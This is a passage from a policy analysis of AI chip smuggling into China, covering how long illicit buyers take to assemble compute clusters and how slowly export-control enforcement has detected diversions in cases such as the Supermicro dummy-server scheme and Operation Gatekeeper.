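Shipping is likely to be the shortest stage, because servers can travel by air. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that in May 2025 an $11 million shipment, whose price and product code suggested AI servers, flew from Malaysia to Shanghai. At the listed unit price, it contained about 42 servers, so three such flights would carry about 1,000 chips. The flight takes hours, but chips that pass through several intermediaries may wait for weeks.

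### What happens after arrival

The consignee of that shipment has servers in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed. Loan filings show that companies installed there one rack with 72 Blackwell chips, another Blackwell server and 32 servers with H200s, The Straits Times reports. Engadget's *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* also lists 22 servers with H800s and 52 with H100s or H200s. At eight chips per server for the older models, the total is under 1,000 chips, though local media described the site as designed for up to 800,000 servers. The filings cover only hardware that companies offered as collateral, so the site may hold many more chips.

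In a still smaller case, Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified 32 Nvidia B300 chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom but could not determine their physical location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

Chinese plans have been far more ambitious. Documents for 39 planned data centres listed over 115,000 H100s and H200s, about 80,500 of them for one state-owned site in Xinjiang, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. People familiar with US investigations doubted that any organised network could supply that many. Epoch AI's later estimate of the total trade makes the number less implausible, but the documents show only what the planners wanted, and there was no direct proof that they had the chips or would get them.

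Around a dozen companies in China offer repairs for restricted Nvidia chips, which Nvidia itself cannot legally repair or replace there, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). One fixes up to 500 chips a month and has a test room that holds 256 servers, and another can fix up to 200. Some sellers also offer their own testing and after-sales service. This seems to contradict Nvidia's claim that using the chips without its support is a "nonstarter". Some of the chips have been running around the clock for years. Tenders show that the Chinese government and military are among the buyers of banned chips.

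Lack of support probably matters more for very large clusters. Nvidia's specialists usually help set up systems with thousands of chips, and a Chinese operator would have to do without them. Repairs would also be harder to get. Industry sources told Reuters (republished by BNN Bloomberg) that a chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs fixing, so a cluster of 10,000 chips would eventually need about 170 to 420 repairs a month. The larger of the two repair firms could handle that. A cluster of 100,000 would need ten times as many, which is several times what both firms can do together. But a violator who wants only one training run of a few months, on fairly new chips, would finish before most of these failures.

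### When scattered chips are enough

A country with 100,000 smuggled chips may not be able to use them as a single cluster. In a large training run the chips constantly exchange results, so slow connections between buildings leave them idle. Mixing old and new chips also causes idle time, because the faster ones wait for the slower ones. Networking is difficult even inside one building. NVIDIA claims that standard Ethernet delivers only 60% of the possible data throughput at the scale of Colossus, against 95% with its own equipment, though it has an obvious interest in the comparison. Smuggled chips also belong to many owners with their own plans for them, so someone would have to buy or requisition the chips, move them and reinstall them. However, developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller clusters, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes, so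 scattered chips are becoming less of an obstacle.

Other uses hardly need a cluster. A company that runs a finished model can have each server, or small group of servers, answer different users. It can also adapt existing models, test research ideas or generate training data in separate places. For this work, 1,000 chips in twenty buildings are nearly as useful as 1,000 in one. Nobody has to gather the chips first, so the assembly time is close to zero, and a regime that monitors only large clusters would miss these uses.

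Some evidence also suggests that smuggled chips have already ended up in a sizeable cluster. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips to develop its next model, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* puts the number of chips in the thousands and notes that Nvidia said it had no evidence of the smuggling operation described. According to Arab News, a senior Trump administration official also claimed in early 2026 that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwells and that the chips were at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, but did not say how the government knew.

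If the claim is true, the cluster did not have to be enormous to matter. Four thousand B200s would equal about 10,000 H100e, five times the 2,000 chips that could have trained DeepSeek-V3 in 58 days. Nvidia began shipping B200s in larger quantities only in 2025, so DeepSeek would probably have gone from purchase to training in less than a year.

### Estimated assembly times

The table below combines these figures. The low illicit estimate assumes the buyer has a finished building with power, gets chips as fast as in the alleged Supermicro scheme (about 14,000 H100e a month), and installs them as they arrive, with the last batch taking 19 days. To get 100,000 H100e, the buyer would have to keep up that pace for seven months, taking over a third of the average monthly flow into China that Epoch AI estimates for 2025.

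The high estimate assumes that the buyer gets a tenth of the 2025 trade, or 4,000 H100e a month, and that installation takes 150 days after the last delivery. Collecting 100,000 H100e at that pace takes 25 months, so even a new building would probably be ready in time. A buyer with worse contacts could take longer.

Some illicit buyers get chips faster than lawful ones. This is plausible because a lawful buyer often has to wait for the manufacturer, while a smuggler may already have the chips in stock.

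The last row shows how much computation each cluster could do in 100 days at 40% of full speed, which Berg and Ho assume for a large training run. They estimate that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and Grok 3 took around 4 × 10²⁶, so 10,000 H100e would be enough to train GPT-4 and 100,000 would nearly be enough to train Grok 3.

The frontier has advanced since those models. A site with 100,000 H100e was among the world's largest in mid-2024, but the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A violator trying to match today's frontier would therefore need much more compute than the largest cluster in the table. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that if an agreement froze the frontier, the target would stay fixed and a secret project would reach it sooner as compute grew.

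| | 1,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful, low | A few days, rented (evidence) | 6 months (evidence) | 4 months, Colossus (evidence) |
| Lawful, high | 6 months, bought (evidence) | 11 months, with 150 days of installation (inference) | 2 years, with a new data centre (evidence) |
| Illicit, low | 3 weeks (inference) | 6 weeks (inference) | 7.5 months (inference) |
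| Illicit, high | 5 months (inference) | 7.5 months (inference) | 2.5 years (inference) |
| Compute from a 100-day run | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (inference) | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (inference) | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (inference) |

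## How export control enforcement finds diverted chips

An illicit buyer needs roughly six weeks to eight months to assemble 10,000 H100e, so enforcers have months at most to notice and prevent it. Licensing officers, sellers and customs officers can stop chips before they reach China, but they mostly have to rely on what the buyer tells them. Inspectors, informants and analysts of trade data often have better evidence. By the time they get it, though, the chips may have been running for months.

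### Licence review

The earliest chance to notice a diversion comes before the chips leave the country, when a company applies for an export licence. BIS screens applications against internal watch lists, and the departments of Defense, Energy and State help review them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says*. BIS can also send an official to visit the buyer before deciding.

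The Commerce Department's inspector general found this process adequate for reducing the risk that BIS wrongly approves exports that might help China's military, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. GAO, Congress's audit office, was more critical. Its *Export Controls* (2025) called for better workforce planning and information sharing, and for BIS to consult the other agencies before changing a licence's conditions.

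A smuggler has no reason to apply for an export license. By default, BIS still denies licenses for the most advanced chips bound for China, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). An honest application would therefore probably fail, and it would also alert BIS. A smuggler can instead name a buyer in a country where approval is easier or unnecessary.

The watch lists also depend on officials keeping them up to date. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), officers could not complete 94 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 on exports that might reach Russia or Belarus, for reasons such as being unable to find the buyer. BIS is supposed to add such buyers to its watch list within days. It did so promptly in 26 cases, took at least 60 days in 53, and did not add the buyer in the other 15. The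 longest delay was 706 days, during which the buyer could have been party to another application without the extra scrutiny.

### The seller's checks on its customer

A seller knows who is paying, how many chips they want and where to deliver them, and can ask for more information before shipping. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that the French-owned server maker 2CRSi told shareholders in November 2026 that a grand jury subpoena it had received concerned a customer it had itself reported to the authorities.

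Not every seller is well placed to check its buyers. AI chip companies typically lack defence companies' experience with sensitive exports, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS. Smugglers also set up buyers that can pass the checks. Most of the Chinese chip sellers that reporters interviewed said they worked with several distributors and used shell companies abroad. On paper, a shell company may look much like one of the many genuine cloud firms that the AI boom has produced.

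Even a careful seller usually loses track of its chips at the first resale. CNAS proposed that BIS require a notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled chip, so that BIS could continue to track it.

### Customs

Customs declarations list the goods, their value and their recipient. If something looks wrong, officers can hold the shipment the same day. In fiscal 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed more than 700 detentions of goods worth over $313 million, and more than 2,600 seizures, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). These figures cover everything BIS controls, not only chips.

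Smugglers can lie on customs declarations. CNAS found that some have relabelled chips as tea or toys, and *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes a Texas case in which the label was "adapter modules". Even an honest declaration may not help much, because the standard customs codes do not distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops, as Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out.

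American officers also see only the first leg of a chip's journey. A shipment to Malaysia can look entirely lawful when it leaves the United States, and evidence of diversion may appear only when someone sends it on to China. Malaysian officers would have to catch that second shipment. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked his country to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips and that he had formed a task force to tighten the rules, Fortune (2025) reported. Malaysia imported $2.74 billion of graphics processors the next month, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*.

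### End-use checks

Specialists at BIS search shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports to choose which exports get an end-use check. They notify the foreign government or the company, and an officer then visits and recommends a rating.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that these specialists had no common method. One looked for transactions that were 12 months old, and another for transactions up to five years old. Both searches come too late to prevent much, because even a slow illicit buyer of 10,000 H100e could have collected the chips and finished a 100-day training run in about 11 months. The specialists also searched through millions of records mostly by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". They did so because BIS's software could not merge data from different sources or flag risky shipments.

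BIS selected only 174 of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a post-shipment check in fiscal 2024, or roughly one in 10,000, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). This ratio overstates the problem somewhat, since most exports are harmless and BIS concentrates on risky ones. But even if its specialists were a hundred times better than chance at picking out illicit shipments, each illicit shipment would have only about a 1% chance of being checked, and a smuggler who sent fifty would have about a 60% chance of never facing a check.

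Checks in China also don't cover the declared destination, where most smuggled chips would be easiest to find. If the smuggler declared Malaysia, BIS would need to check there.

Officers found signs of a violation in 38 of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and could not complete another 94. BIS had picked these cases as high-risk, so the rate would be lower for exports in general. One of the 94 involved a company that didn't answer BIS's request and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods were supposedly going. The officer recommended adding it to BIS's public list of unverified buyers, but nobody nominated it.

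A favourable result from a visit is limited evidence that chips have not been diverted, because the buyer may know in advance that an officer is coming and can move the chips after the officer leaves. Chips that regularly reported their location would give BIS some information between visits.

BIS also lost track of some end-use checks it had approved. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that 99 of the 642 checks for China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024 were still open, including 23 that had never taken place. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year, even though officers had made most of the visits. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, specialists had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the audit. BIS agreed to improve its monitoring but objected to the conclusion that its enforcement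 was inadequate, arguing that these checks are only one part of it. The auditors replied that the checks are the main way BIS verifies that buyers have not diverted exports.

### BIS's budget and staff

BIS had a budget of $191 million in fiscal 2024, including $86 million for export enforcement. It asked for $303 million for fiscal 2026, and Congress provided $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The $44 million increase over fiscal 2024 would pay for about 90 more enforcement staff if BIS spent all of it on them, based on the cost per position in its request. Peters (2026), BIS's head of export enforcement, thanked Congress for the money in February but said resources were still "spread thin".

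Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026) reports that BIS has asked for much more money for fiscal 2027. The staff figures in the middle column come from the 2025 budget request, so they don't include anyone hired with the new money.

| | Latest figure | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS budget | $235 million (fiscal 2026) | $450 million |
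| Criminal investigators | About 150 (2025) | 290 more |
| Export control officers abroad | 12 (2025) | 40 more |
| End-use checks a year, worldwide | Over 1,440 (fiscal 2024) | Not specified |

The 12 officers abroad work from ten cities, including Beijing, Hong Kong, Singapore and Taipei. None is based in Malaysia, Vietnam or Thailand. If they did every end-use check, each would do about 120 a year, though agents from the United States do some of them. At home, the average field agent handles 23 cases, while FBI and Homeland Security agents who do comparable work handle 6 to 10. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects that reducing its agents' caseloads to that level would speed up detection.

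The trade that BIS polices is much larger than its budget. Malaysia's graphics processor imports in April 2025 alone were worth about 14 times BIS's budget for that whole year. CNAS also estimates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, and compares this with a BIS enforcement budget of $55 million. The budget figure seems too low, since BIS's total for export enforcement was $86 million in 2024, but the estimated profit exceeds both amounts.

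Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). He may be right, since BIS enforcement cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and generated $192 million in penalties, according to Peters. But the largest recent penalties Peters lists were against Cadence, which makes chip-design software, and Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment. These penalties are weak evidence of how quickly BIS can find smuggled chips.

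### Manufacturers' visits and tips

Nvidia's specialists may visit a customer to set up a large cluster, and a server maker may visit to audit the buyer or repair its machines. Such a visit could reveal missing servers within weeks of delivery. But a smuggler can use independent repair firms and stage equipment for an audit, and if the servers went through a reseller, the manufacturer may not know whom to visit.

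A tip can come even earlier, because an employee or a competitor may know about a scheme before the first chips ship. But BIS can't rely on someone coming forward.

Enforcers can encourage people to report violations. BIS already reduces penalties for companies that report their own. The engineering company Exyte paid $1.5 million instead of a possible $5 million or more after disclosing a violation, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*. Leniency probably helps more with careless exporters than with smugglers, who are unlikely to turn themselves in. Rewards for informants might work better. CNAS recommends a programme modelled on one run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which has helped the commission collect at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. A bill introduced in the Senate in April 2025 would create a similar programme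 for export controls.

Some sellers advertise openly. The CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, many with photographs. Listings can appear soon after the chips arrive, or even before, but they may be fake or duplicated, and they don't identify the exporter that let the chips through.

### What trade data reveal, and when

When goods move between two countries, one normally records an export and the other an import. Large differences between the two records can indicate smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips smuggled through Malaysia. Such a gap would make sense if smugglers hide the destination from Malaysian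 officials but see less need to hide the origin from Chinese officials, who don't enforce American controls.

Trade records also differ for innocent reasons. Import values usually include freight and insurance. Malaysia might record servers that travel through Singapore as exports to Singapore, while China records them as imports from Malaysia. Freight could not explain a sixfold difference, but indirect routes might explain some of it. The totals don't show which servers contained restricted chips, or who bought them.

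C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates smuggling through public records, looked at individual transactions instead. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the gap that Epoch AI found. C4ADS also searched Chinese government procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million as part of much larger contracts. Unlike national totals, these records show which companies and routes were involved, but they cover only chips that someone explicitly mentioned in a document. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

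A smaller investigation, AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), used export data to find six shipments worth $642,060, some of which went through Vietnam. The table shows how long each finding took to become public after the shipments or purchases.

| Finding | Period covered | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEOW/INPACT, shipments through Vietnam | July and October 2024 | May 2025 | 7 to 11 months |
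| C4ADS, Chinese procurement contracts | July 2025 to January 2026 | July 2026 | About 6 to 12 months |
| C4ADS, shipments through three countries | 2023 to 2025 | September 2026 | 8 months to 3 years 8 months |
| Epoch AI, gap in Malaysian trade | 2024 to 2025 | September 2026 | 8 months to 2 years 8 months |

All of these would come too late to stop a fast buyer from assembling 10,000 H100e, and mostly too late to stop a slow one. They could still help BIS close a route or investigate the companies that used it.

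Much of the delay comes from the time analysis takes, since basic customs figures can be available much sooner. By 15 April 2025, for example, an X user had posted Taiwanese data showing a surge in probable AI chip exports to Malaysia. But the user suggested that buyers might be rushing to beat new US controls due in May, or that Malaysian firms might be processing the goods before shipping them elsewhere. BIS has more detailed records and could probably investigate such a surge within weeks if it had better software and enough analysts.

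### Chinese-owned buyers in the United States

C4ADS's third finding is that the ultimate owners of Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company under investigation for diversion, may have ties to China. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. A CBS News investigation published in November 2026 raises the same ownership issue inside the United States, where checking the country of delivery reveals nothing unusual.

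It describes two California companies with Chinese parents. One, RiCloud AI, is a data centre company in San Jose that belongs to a group with headquarters in Shenzhen. It became an Nvidia partner within ten weeks of its incorporation and later gained "preferred" status, which brings priority access to advanced chips. In 2026, it agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to a Taiwanese company previously known mainly for selling whisky. Nvidia classifies sales to RiCloud AI as American in its filings.

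The other company, Aivres, makes servers. It used to share the name of its Chinese parent, Inspur, but changed it after the US government blacklisted several Inspur companies in March 2023. A New York Times analysis of trade records, cited by CBS News, found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion worth of computers with Blackwell chips. The chips went to Megaspeed and another company in Malaysia, which used them to provide cloud services to the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance.

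None of these transactions is necessarily illegal. Export controls apply when goods leave the country, so Nvidia needs no export licence to deliver chips to a company in San Jose, even if that company has a Chinese owner. Aivres itself is not on the blacklist. The cloud services for Alibaba and ByteDance predate the November 2026 rule on remote access.

Without a licence, it would be illegal to send the chips on to China or to export them to a blacklisted company or a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country. The government has not accused RiCloud AI or its parent of wrongdoing. In November 2026 it blacklisted Megaspeed, which denies any wrongdoing.

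BIS has written a rule that would extend blacklist restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but it paused the rule until 9 November 2026, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. The rule would apply to exports, so it would not by itself stop Nvidia from selling to a California subsidiary.

Sellers can screen buyers by ownership as well as address, and the results can differ greatly. In November 2025 Nvidia began reporting sales by the location of the customer's headquarters instead of its billing address, which added $7.9 billion to the 2024 figure for China. Many of those sales may have been lawful, because Nvidia can sell weaker chips to Chinese companies without a special licence. Ownership screening would therefore flag many legitimate customers along with any smugglers, and someone would still have to find out where the chips went.

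## How long detection took in known smuggling cases

American prosecutors have brought at least six cases over AI chips allegedly bound for China, and the court records give dates for events that can only be inferred from trade data. A seller may suspect a buyer long before officials do. Officials may then stop a shipment months before they arrest anyone, and a court may keep the charges secret for months after the arrest. The detection time for a case therefore depends on which of these events counts as detection. Where a defendant has not pleaded guilty, the account below is the prosecutors' allegation.

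### The Supermicro case

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected with it: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant.

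According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Company-1 claimed to be the end user. The servers travelled through Taiwan to Company-1, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The $2.5 billion covers all of Company-1's purchases, and prosecutors have given a value for the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth were diverted.

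Bloomberg later identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and named the Chinese company Alibaba as one of the final customers, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. Alibaba denies any dealings with OBON and says its data centres have never used banned Nvidia chips.

| Date | Event (alleged, apart from the charges and the plea) |
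|---|---|
| October 2023 | The scheme begins |
| 2024 | Company-1 starts buying servers |
| October 2024 | Supermicro pauses shipments during an audit, then resumes them |
| Late April to mid-May 2025 | At least $510 million worth of servers go to China |
| August 2025 | Supermicro audits Company-1, which presents dummy servers |
| December 2025 | The Commerce Department inspects Company-1, which presents dummy servers again |
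| 19 March 2026 | Police arrest Liaw and Sun, and the charges become public |
| 8 October 2026 | Sun pleads guilty |

The starting date comes from the indictment, as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The October 2024 pause comes from a weaker source, Blockport's *Three Tied to Super Micro, OBON Indicted in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026), which wrongly states that the indictment names OBON. But Blockport also describes trade data that would fit a pause, in which OBON's imports of AI servers fell during that time and surged the following April and May.

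Some of Supermicro's staff were suspicious. As Company-1's orders grew, the compliance team put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds removed. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data centre space for everything it was buying.

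There was also a public warning in 2024, when Reuters reported that China was acquiring banned Nvidia chips in servers from Supermicro and other companies (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, 2026, *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer with helping smuggle billions*). That report may not have concerned Company-1, but it gave the company and BIS a reason to look closely at large orders from new buyers.

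If Blockport's date is right, the largest known burst of diversion came about six months after the seller had paused to check its customer. The suspicion had little effect because the people who allegedly ran the scheme were senior enough to overrule it.

The burst also had a deadline, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for shipments to Southeast Asia from mid-May 2025. According to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*, Liaw allegedly wrote to a Company-1 executive in January, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" About a fifth of the total shipments by value then moved in a few weeks.

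The smugglers shipped the $510 million worth of servers, an estimated 29,000 H100e, in about three weeks rather than the two months allowed for earlier. They could hardly have kept up this pace, because the other four-fifths of the orders were spread over much of two years. But a cluster large enough to train GPT-4 in about three weeks could have shipped between one audit and the next.

### The dummy servers

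The Justice Department alleges that when Supermicro's auditors visited a warehouse in August 2025, the servers they had come to see were already in China and the warehouse contained non-working replicas. It says the defendants staged thousands of these replicas during the scheme.

One auditor allegedly did not inspect even the dummies. According to *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026), Sun supplied photos and videos of them while the auditor was being entertained elsewhere at Company-1's expense.

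Some of the same dummies were in the warehouse again when the Commerce Department inspected it in December. Sun and another broker had allegedly used a hair dryer to swap labels and serial number stickers, and packed the dummies in Supermicro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. Sun also made false statements to the Commerce officer, according to the indictment.

The August and December checks were not independent. Company-1 could reuse the dummy servers from the first check in the second, so passing in August left it better prepared for December. Counting boxes and reading serial numbers was also a weak test, since a dummy can pass it. Having a sample of the servers run a program would have been harder to fake.

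The December inspection may not have fooled anyone. Prosecutors filed charges about three months later, which seems quick for a case of this size, so investigators may already have distrusted Company-1 when they arranged the visit. If so, the inspection may have been useful mainly as a source of evidence.

Even a perfect audit in August would have come too late for some purposes. If the 29,000 H100e had run at 40% of full speed from mid-May, they would have performed about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-August, four times Berg and Ho's estimate for GPT-4's training. The total would have reached 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the December inspection and 3 × 10²⁶ by the March arrests, the latter being about three-quarters of their estimate for Grok 3. The real totals for any one project were probably lower, because installation takes time and prosecutors describe several customers, but the calculation also leaves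 out whatever Company-1 diverted before and after those three weeks.

The court case will take much longer. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including a conspiracy to obstruct justice that was not among the original charges, and the court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). That is almost four years after the scheme allegedly began. Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). The court moved the trial from November to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

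Supermicro said in August 2026 that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. It based this on an inquiry led by two of its own directors and conducted by an outside law firm, which is weaker evidence than a court's finding. If the conclusion is correct, most of the seller's management did not notice a $2.5 billion scheme for about two years.

### Operation Gatekeeper

Officials were much faster in Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation in Texas. According to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, central defendant Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025.

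Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* gives the most precise dates. Hsu inspected a batch of chips in North Carolina on 12 November 2024. The batch left for Singapore on 25 November, labelled "Computer Servers" in the paperwork, and went on to Hong Kong without a licence. Commerce Department agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta on 24 February 2025, 91 days after that shipment left.

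At the H100's launch price, those 32 chips would be worth about $1.1 million, less than 1% of the $160 million. The smuggling attempts went on until May, when officers arrested Hsu. According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), the authorities seized millions of dollars' worth of chips and prevented about $100 million worth from leaving. At most $60 million worth could have got out, or fewer than 2,000 chips at the H100's launch price. This was a success by the standards of these cases, even though the scheme continued after the first seizure.

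The public learned of all this only on 8 December 2025, when the court unsealed some of the records. Hsu had been arrested about seven months earlier and had pleaded guilty two months earlier. The investigation was still growing. On 28 November, BIS agent Tyler Fox had sworn an affidavit for another sealed complaint in the same court (Fox, 2025, *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*), and prosecutors announced two related arrests in New York and Virginia. Publicizing the case in May might have warned the other suspects.

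Ganjei, the US attorney in charge, called this the first conviction in an AI diversion case. It came three years after the first chip controls.

### Smaller cases

The scheme at ALX Solutions, a US company, allegedly ran longer than any other covered here. Its two founders set up the company shortly after the October 2022 controls, and the Justice Department says it exported controlled chips from then until July 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025). The charges became public in August 2025. Investigators reviewing its export and business records found at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, none of which had ever paid ALX for the goods.

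Payments that do not match the shipments are a warning sign that customs officers cannot see. Hao Global, a shell company with almost no assets, received more than $50 million in transfers that prosecutors tied to China. Company-1's payments to Supermicro passed through banks in New York. Someone has to combine bank and export records, because banks usually don't know what was shipped and export officers usually don't know who paid for it. Investigators did this in the ALX case, but apparently only after the company had been trading for years.

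The Janford Realtor case was smaller but still took more than two years to reach a public charge. Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 with a conspiracy that they date from September 2023. The defendants allegedly used Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never sold any property, to send 400 Nvidia A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Officials stopped two further attempts, which involved ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. The 400 A100s equal only about 130 H100e, too few to train a frontier model.

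In another case, private companies noticed a problem before any chips moved. In October 2023, one of the defendants ordered servers for a supposed Thai customer, and 600 of them would have contained chips from a Californian manufacturer (4,800 chips, if each server held eight). The manufacturer reviewed the order in February 2024 and could not verify the end user, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two US Citizens Charged*, and the sale fell through.

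Two months later, the same defendant allegedly returned to the same seller in the name of a second Thai company, asked for another 500 servers, and signed a certificate stating that this company would use them. A buyer whose order is refused can return under another name or try a competitor that doesn't know about the first attempt.

### The TSMC dies

The largest known diversion may have involved dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B chip rather than Nvidia products. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. Huawei has been on the US blacklist since 2019 and cannot legally buy such dies from TSMC. But government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of them for buyers acting on Huawei's behalf, and that Huawei now had them all.

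In October 2024, Reuters reported that the Canadian firm TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei product and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025.

An Ascend 910B is about a third as fast as an H100, so two million dies would equal roughly 650,000 H100 equivalents if all of them became working chips. This is comparable to Epoch AI's estimate of all finished chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Some dies would have failed during packaging, which lowers the total.

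The halt came within weeks of the discovery, so almost all of the delay was in detection. The discovery depended on taking apart a finished product, which was possible only after the manufacturer had made the dies and the buyer had packaged and sold them. TSMC could have detected the problem much earlier because it had the design of every chip it made. An order from a small design firm for an AI processor, in quantities suited to a giant company, should prompt questions. The length of the delay cannot be calculated because the date of the first illicit order is not established.

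### Megaspeed and Earthmade

The most important dates are still missing for two of the biggest suspected diversions. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the US was investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. BIS blacklisted the company 13 months later, but prosecutors had not announced charges.

If Megaspeed began diverting chips with its first imports in 2022, nearly four years or more passed before it was blacklisted. But nobody has shown publicly that it did, and a company can import chips lawfully for years before it diverts any. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed during the investigation, so here too, supply ended before the formal penalty.

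Constantin reports that the Earthmade case became public in early October 2026, when prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. If the chips and prices resembled those in the Supermicro case, the servers would amount to about 17,000 H100e. If the charge is accurate, diversion on this scale does not require the help of a large server maker's co-founder.

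### The delays compared

The table measures each delay from the month the alleged scheme began. "Last known shipment" is the last dated export or, in Hsu's case, the last attempt. A dash marks an interval that cannot be determined from the available dates.

| Case | Start | Months to first known suspicion | Months to last known shipment | Months to public charges | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
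| Supermicro (alleged, one guilty plea) | October 2023 | 12 (the seller) | 19 | 29 | At least $510 million diverted, of $2.5 billion bought |
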